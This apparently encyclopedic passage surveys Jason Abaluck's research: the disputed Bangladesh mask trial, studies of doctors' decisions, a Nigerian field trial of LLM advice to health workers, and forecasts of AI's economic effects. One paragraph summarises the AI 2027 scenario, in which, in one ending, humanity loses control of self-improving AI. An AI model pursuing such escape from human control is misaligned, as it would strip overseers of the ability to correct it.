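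In his letter, Abaluck replied that the campaign villages had more people in the study, so more people could fall ill. At the control villages' rate, the campaign villages would have had roughly 1,200 cases. Using the rates, the team estimated that the campaign had prevented 105 cases. The team had registered an analysis of rates before the trial, and Abaluck described the focus on raw counts as "reverse p-hacking". P-hacking means trying different analyses until one produces a statistically significant result, and he was accusing Recht of choosing one that would not. He also said that the size of the effect was at the low end of what earlier observational studies implied, after allowing for how few people changed their behaviour.

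GiveWell had expected a larger effect. In 2020, its lead investigator on the grant estimated a 56% chance that the trial would find a statistically significant reduction in COVID-19 of more than 20%, and a 5% chance that it would find a significant reduction of less than 10%.

Abaluck was right that counts mislead when the groups differ in size, but rates also mislead if staff enrolled different kinds of people in the two groups. Chikina, Pegden and Recht (2021) raised this problem next in *A note on sampling biases in the Bangladesh mask trial*, asking why the campaign villages had about 9% more participants. Staff first mapped the households in each village, supposedly without knowing which villages would get the campaign, and mapped 4.5% more in the campaign villages. Then other staff, who did know, visited the households to ask for consent. They recorded more households as unreachable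 in control villages. Chance alone would almost never produce so large a difference at the consent step (p = 10⁻¹¹).

Perhaps staff with free masks tried harder to find people at home. If the extra people they found were healthier than average, or less inclined to report symptoms, they would lower the measured rate of illness in the campaign villages even if masks did nothing. If the campaign had no effect and the extra 9% had half the usual rate of cases, the overall rate would be about 4% lower in the campaign villages. If none of the extra people were cases, it would be about 8% lower. The imbalance could therefore explain a good part of the result, but it could explain nearly all of it only if almost none of the extra participants were cases.

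Abaluck and colleagues had noticed part of the problem. They found more people aged 18 to 30 in the campaign villages and suspected that some families had passed off teenagers as adults to get more masks. Their conclusions did not change when they left out this age group. This check helps, but it does not account for the households that staff failed to reach.

### Symptoms, blinding and chance

In a drug trial, patients usually don't know whether they have received the drug or a dummy pill, but people in a mask trial know whether they are wearing a mask. People in the campaign villages might have played down a mild cough because they felt protected, which would exaggerate the benefit, or they might have become more alert to symptoms, which would understate it. Abaluck acknowledged the problem in his letter and said the direction of the bias was unclear.

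The blood test only partly solves the problem of relying on reported symptoms, because staff tested only people who had first reported them. The antibodies could also date from an infection before the trial. Among people with symptoms, similar shares agreed to give blood in the campaign villages (40.2%) and the control villages (39.3%), though those who agreed may still have differed in other ways.

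Chance is a more plausible explanation for the main result than for the result on symptoms alone. The confidence interval around the main ratio only just excludes 1. Abaluck and colleagues checked the result by repeatedly swapping the labels "campaign" and "control" at random within pairs of villages and recalculating the effect. About 7% of these shuffles produced a reduction at least as large as the real one. Counting increases of the same size as well would raise the figure to about 14%, well above the usual 5% threshold. Chikina and colleagues used a simpler test, which ranks the differences between paired villages, and found no significant effect on either the number or the rate of confirmed cases.

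Reported symptoms fell more clearly, from 8.60% to 7.63% (0.88 [0.83, 0.93]), and Chikina and colleagues also found the difference in rates significant. This was the trial's most precise health result, but also its least objective, because changes in what people report could affect it most.

A trial that took blood from everyone, or from a random sample, would avoid much of this difficulty. Abaluck wrote in November 2021 that the team had obtained funding to repeat the whole study and test people with and without symptoms. In the 2024 interview, he instead talked about exploring studies of other respiratory infections, for example in schools.

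### How evidence reviews treated the trial

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined the Bangladesh trial with older ones, many about influenza. In the resulting review, *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*, Jefferson, Dooley and colleagues (2023) concluded that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference". The pooled ratio was 0.95 [0.84, 1.09] for illness resembling influenza or COVID-19 and 1.01 [0.72, 1.42] for laboratory-confirmed infections. Both intervals include the 9% reduction found in Bangladesh, so the review does not contradict the trial.

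Many commentators took the review to mean that masks do not work. Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called that reading inaccurate in a March 2023 statement. She wrote that the review had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of viruses, and that the results were inconclusive. As an example, she cited the Bangladesh trial, in which 42.3% of people in the campaign villages wore masks, compared with 13.3% in the other villages. Cochrane apologised for the wording of its summary and planned to change it, but dropped the plan in June 2024 after discussions with the review's authors.

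*Effectiveness of face masks for reducing transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (Boulos, Curran and colleagues, 2023) reached a more favourable conclusion by looking only at COVID-19 and including observational studies. The reviewers judged that masks had generally reduced transmission, which was also the finding of 39 of the 47 studies on the question. Only two of the 47 were randomised trials, the one in Bangladesh and a smaller one in Denmark, and the reviewers rated both at high risk of bias. The observational studies often reported much larger benefits, but nearly all had more serious weaknesses, such as failing to separate the effect of masks from that of other precautions.

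## Doctors' decisions, an AI trial in Nigeria and public comment on AI, 2016 to 2026

### Tests and drugs for the right patients

In his research on doctors, Abaluck has mainly asked whether they give tests and drugs to the patients who would benefit most. Doctors have training that insurance buyers lack, but they work under time pressure and with incomplete information.

*The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (2016), which earned the 2017 honourable mention, is about CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Abaluck, Leila Agha and three co-authors found that emergency doctors often failed to scan the patients at highest risk. They estimated that this lowered the share of scans that found a clot by about a third.

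A 2020 working paper, *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, dealt with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Blood thinners prevent many of these strokes but can cause bleeding, so doctors have guidelines on which patients should take them. Doctors who knew the guideline followed it more closely but still often departed from it. Abaluck and his co-authors estimated that stricter adherence would prevent more strokes than making more doctors aware of the guideline.

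In their working paper on drug trials, Abaluck, Agha and Sachin Shah used cancer patients' records and found that those most likely to suffer serious side effects were much less likely to join a trial. As a result, the trials made the drugs look safer than they are for the people who later take them.

### Two drafts of every care plan

Large language models (LLMs) might correct some of these errors by reading a patient's notes and pointing out what the clinician has missed. In several studies, they had diagnosed about as well as general physicians on written tests and in simulated cases. Such tests usually supply the relevant facts, whereas in a clinic someone first has to get them from the patient.

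In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested an LLM with real patients at two private clinics in Kano, in northern Nigeria. Like the mask trial, this was field work in a poor country, this time funded by the Gates Foundation and the World Bank. The team included the computer scientist Robert Pless, the World Bank economist Anja Sautmann, Aaron Schwartz of the University of Pennsylvania and Nirmal Ravi of EHA Clinics, which runs both sites.

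The LLM advised 21 community health extension workers, who hold a three-year diploma and normally work under a nurse or physician. In understaffed public clinics, they are often the main source of care. Between 30 January and 26 May 2025 they saw 660 patients. A worker examined each patient and drafted a care plan with a diagnosis, any tests, and prescriptions that could depend on the test results. The worker then sent the draft to the LLM through the clinic's electronic records, read its comments and wrote a second version. The researchers had taught the workers that the comments could be wrong and that they should adopt only those they agreed with.

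Neither draft affected the patient's care. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient from scratch, wrote a separate plan and gave the treatment. Later, usually that evening or the next day, the physician compared the worker's two drafts, labelled A and B in random order, without being told which was which.

The comparison is therefore between two plans for the same patient, which the team wrote as

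Yᵢₖ = aᵢ + βk + cAᵢₖ + εᵢₖ

Here Y is an outcome, such as whether the plan for patient i contains an error, and k is 0 for the first draft and 1 for the second. a stands for everything about the patient that is the same for both drafts, and β is the average effect of the LLM's advice. A marks the draft the physician read first, which matters because physicians tended to judge that draft more harshly.

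No group of workers revised their plans without the LLM, so if a second look alone improves plans, the trial would tend to overstate the LLM's benefit.

A software error also meant that physicians always saw the unassisted draft first in the early weeks, until 25 February. The team therefore analysed the physicians' ratings only for the 491 later patients, about 450 of whom had usable ratings.

### What the workers and physicians thought

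After receiving the LLM's comments, the health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients, diagnoses for 41% and tests for 33%. They said the tool had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases, and everyone who answered the exit survey wanted to use it again.

On 12 March 2025, while the trial was running, Abaluck described "The Bridge Builder's Fallacy" on Bluesky. This is the mistake of assuming that observation shows whether something works as easily as it does for a bridge, which either stands or collapses. The post did not mention the trial, but medical advice illustrates the problem well, since many patients recover whatever the clinician does. The workers in the trial also reported LLM errors inconsistently. They recorded an error in only 0.5% of cases, but 56% of them agreed in the exit survey that the LLM made errors. Reporting an error during the study required a written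 explanation, which may have discouraged them.

The physicians judged that 64% of the first drafts contained some error and that about four in ten left out a diagnosis, a medicine or an instruction the patient needed. With the LLM's advice, the share of plans with any error fell by only 0.9 percentage points [−4.0, 2.2]. Missing medicines became 2.5 points less common and missing instructions 2.2 points less common, while missed diagnoses did not change. The number of tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

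Physicians also estimated how much healthy life a patient would lose if the clinic followed the worker's plan instead of the physician's, using a scale with reference points from research on illness and life expectancy. The average loss for the first drafts was about 1,018 hours, or six weeks. The LLM's advice reduced it by an estimated 147 hours, but the interval ran from a reduction of 840 hours to an increase of 545, so the trial was too small to measure the average effect on serious harm precisely. The proportion of plans with very large losses fell by about one percentage point, which is weak evidence that the advice prevented a few bad mistakes.

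The physicians thought both drafts equally harmful in 51% of cases. They preferred the assisted draft only slightly more often than the unassisted one, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

### What the laboratory tests showed

Physicians can be wrong, so the researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. They limited the urinary tract infection test to women and girls aged seven or over, and the anaemia test to adults.

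| Condition | Patients with symptoms and a positive test | Tests in first draft | Tests in second draft | Tests ordered by physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 2.6% | 54.4% | 50.4% | 24.0% |
| Urinary tract infection | 4.2% | 7.6% | 11.6% | 4.0% |
| Anaemia | 10.9% | 9.1% | 14.5% | 4.5% |

The workers had ordered far too many malaria tests for the dry season, when the disease is rare, and the LLM's advice led them to order somewhat fewer. For the other two conditions they ordered more, but mostly for the wrong people. The second drafts added 27 anaemia tests, of which one (3.7%) was positive, whereas testing everyone eligible would have found anaemia in about 11%. The 15 additional urine tests also included one positive. At about 50 cents each, those tests might still be worth the money.

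In their second drafts, workers removed 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In the positive case, the LLM had told the worker to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

Across the three conditions, 7.4% of the treatment decisions in the first drafts were wrong, for example because the worker prescribed the wrong dose or planned to treat someone who turned out not to have the disease. The LLM's advice lowered this rate by a statistically insignificant 0.4 percentage points.

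### What later reviewers saw in the notes

The most favourable results came from three academic physicians in Kano with four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine. They read the physician's notes and test results but did not meet the patients, and they judged the two drafts without knowing which was which. Two of them reviewed each of 59 cases. The table compares their judgments with those of the on-site physicians for the same patients. Changes are in percentage points, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

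| Judgment | On-site physicians | Academic reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| First drafts with any error | 93.2% | 63.4% |
| Change in any error | −3.6 [−13.0, 5.8] | −15.8 [−24.4, −7.2] |
| Change in risk of short-term harm | −5.0 [−17.2, 7.2] | −12.5 [−21.1, −3.9] |
| Change in risk of long-term harm | −6.5 [−14.3, 1.3] | −8.4 [−13.5, −3.3] |

The team picked cases in which the on-site physician had expected a large loss from the first draft or a large change between the drafts, rather than a random sample, so the reviewers' figures do not apply to all 660 patients. The intervals also overlap, so chance could explain some of the gap. Chance is less likely to explain why the two groups preferred different drafts. The reviewers judged the assisted draft less harmful much more often than the unassisted one, while the on-site physicians slightly favored the unassisted draft.

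The researchers read through the cases and found that patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure accounted for much of the disagreement. The LLM's comments led workers to do more about blood pressure, and the reviewers rated this more favorably than the on-site physicians did. The reviewers may have been right, since they had more training and may have understood the long-term dangers better. But the on-site physicians had met the patients, and may have thought that a person who came in with a fever had more urgent problems or would not keep taking blood pressure pills.

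A reviewer who has only the notes also cannot notice a symptom that nobody wrote down. Such a reviewer can mostly check whether the notes are complete and consistent, and an LLM is good at making them so. Abaluck and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies of LLM support in working clinics, and both judged the quality of care by later review.

The on-site physicians were also an imperfect standard. Their own plans would have missed most of the anaemia and urinary infections that the tests revealed, although they saw those results before rating the drafts. They could guess which draft the LLM had helped with somewhat better than chance, and they gave higher ratings to drafts they believed were assisted. Adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results. The evidence for a large general improvement is weak, because neither the physicians' assessments nor the laboratory tests showed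 one.

### Advice good and bad

The researchers then used a newer LLM, GPT-5, to sort the advice. The clinic's LLM had suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient, despite instructions to be concise. About 53% of the suggestions would have moved the worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the direction of the rest was unclear.

The workers barely distinguished good suggestions from bad, which limited how useful such advice could be. They followed about 37% of the suggestions that would have brought them closer to the physician and 34% of those that would have taken them further away. People often propose keeping a "human in the loop" as a safeguard against AI errors, but this gave little protection here, probably because workers who could reliably spot bad suggestions would have needed less help.

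To test whether poor notes had made the LLM's suggestions worse, the team replaced the worker's description of each patient with the physician's and generated new comments. The suggestions about laboratory tests improved, but the LLM still made more than one suggestion per patient that departed from the physician's plan, so better information from the patient would have solved only part of the problem.

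The main text of the paper does not name the LLM that gave the advice, but it was a model available in early 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 after the last patient's visit. The results do not measure how well a newer model would choose tests or how many poor suggestions it would make. The trial also did not test an LLM that questions patients directly or one that replies when a worker disagrees. A better model would give better advice from the same notes, but the patient's care would still depend on what the worker asked and which suggestions the worker accepted.

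Nobody measured whether patients became healthier, since the LLM did not influence their treatment. The patients were also sicker or had more complicated cases than those the workers are meant to handle alone. The worker would normally have referred the patient to a physician 77% of the time.

### Posts on AI, January to April 2025

On 22 January 2025 Abaluck predicted on Bluesky that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, would make the world more "explicitly transactional". Norms, such as not asking a stranger for an hour of help, now limit the demands people make on one another's time. Abaluck expected that payment would have to limit these demands instead. For example, if agents made requests almost effortless to send, busy people might start charging for replies.

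A week later he wrote that people might be only a few years from getting "brutally honest feedback" on their lives from "an entity that knows better", such as being told to change jobs or find a different partner. He thought many people might then live very differently. The AI would have to know what is good for someone better than their own choices reveal, a difficulty Abaluck faced in his work on drug plans. People would also have to act on the advice, but in his Oregon trial, employees who could use a tool that recommended health plans bought much the same plans as before.

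On 10 February he wrote that, until robots become very dexterous, people with little training could do many manual tasks by following detailed AI instructions through headphones. He asked how this would affect the economy but did not answer. If it worked, it could raise less-trained people's pay by letting them do skilled jobs, or lower it by making their own skills matter less. The trial in Kano, then in its second week, was testing a looser version of the idea, in which the workers had some training and could ignore the advice.

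In an 11 March post about literature, Abaluck said he expected good AI writing soon and thought it would show how much authors draw on other books rather than on life.

### The argument about self-improvement

On 23 April he recommended *AI 2027* to all economists. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors had published this scenario earlier in the month. In it, a fictional American company builds AI systems that surpass the best human programmers in early 2027. The company uses them to speed up its own research, and each generation of AI helps build a more capable one. By about the end of the year the systems outperform people at every kind of mental work. In one ending the company races ahead and humanity loses control of AI, and in the other the company slows down and keeps control.

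On the way, the systems reach what many people call artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Some authors require only that AI outperform most workers, particularly in office jobs.

In the same post, Abaluck accepted that all earlier transformative technologies had spread slowly, but argued that AI is different because it can improve itself through "superhuman software engineering". Unlike a steam engine, which could not design a better one, AI is largely software and can help write its next version.

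Suppose, for example, that a new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop and that each generation doubles the speed of research. The next generation then takes six months, the one after that three, and any number of generations would fit into two years. But if each generation is also twice as hard to develop as the last, every one takes 12 months. Progress accelerates only if AI speeds up research faster than the remaining problems get harder.

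Programming is also only part of AI research. If it takes up 40% of a project and AI reduces that time to zero, the project still takes 60% as long as before, which makes it about 1.7 times as fast. For a larger speedup, AI would have to shorten the other steps, such as choosing experiments and waiting for computers to run them.

Even if AI improved very quickly in the laboratory, other organisations might adopt it slowly. A hospital has to connect new software to its records, retrain staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. Kevin Bryan, a Toronto economist who later worked with Abaluck, argued in an interview with Empiricrafting that the main constraint on AI's value is integrating it into organisations. Abaluck's argument could still hold if AI became able to do much of this work itself, such as writing the connecting software and training staff. AI would have less influence over laws,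 licensing and whether people trust it.

### Asking economists and AI experts

In March 2026 Abaluck and Bryan, with 13 co-authors, published a large survey on these questions, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026). The survey separated how capable AI will become from how that will affect the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 the team questioned 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate track records, and 401 members of the public.

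Respondents gave probabilities to three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and compresses years of research into months or days. On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

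Their forecasts for the economy were much less dramatic. The median economist expected American output to grow by 2.5% a year up to 2030, compared with a typical official forecast of 2.0%. Economists gave reasons such as slow adoption, an ageing population and infrastructure bottlenecks.

Even when asked to assume the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, while the AI experts expected 5.3%. The economy doubles in about 20 years at 3.5% and in a little over 13 at 5.3%. Economists also predicted that in the rapid scenario the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attributed roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

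The researchers found that experts disagreed about long-run effects mainly because they differed over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differed over how fast AI would improve. An economist could therefore accept the account of the technology in *AI 2027* and still expect the economy to change slowly.

There are serious economic arguments on both sides. In some theoretical models, AI that automates both production and research creates a feedback loop in which growth keeps accelerating. MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that realistic near-term adoption would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, largely because AI could not yet reliably or profitably do many of the tasks it might affect. Such an estimate would change if AI could do many more tasks, but doubts about how fast organisations adopt it would remain.

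The survey measures opinion, and only 147 of the 4,866 experts the team contacted completed it. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, but weighting the answers to correct for experience and location made little difference to the main results. The published figures are forecasts by groups of respondents, so readers cannot tell from them how fast Abaluck himself expects the economy to grow.
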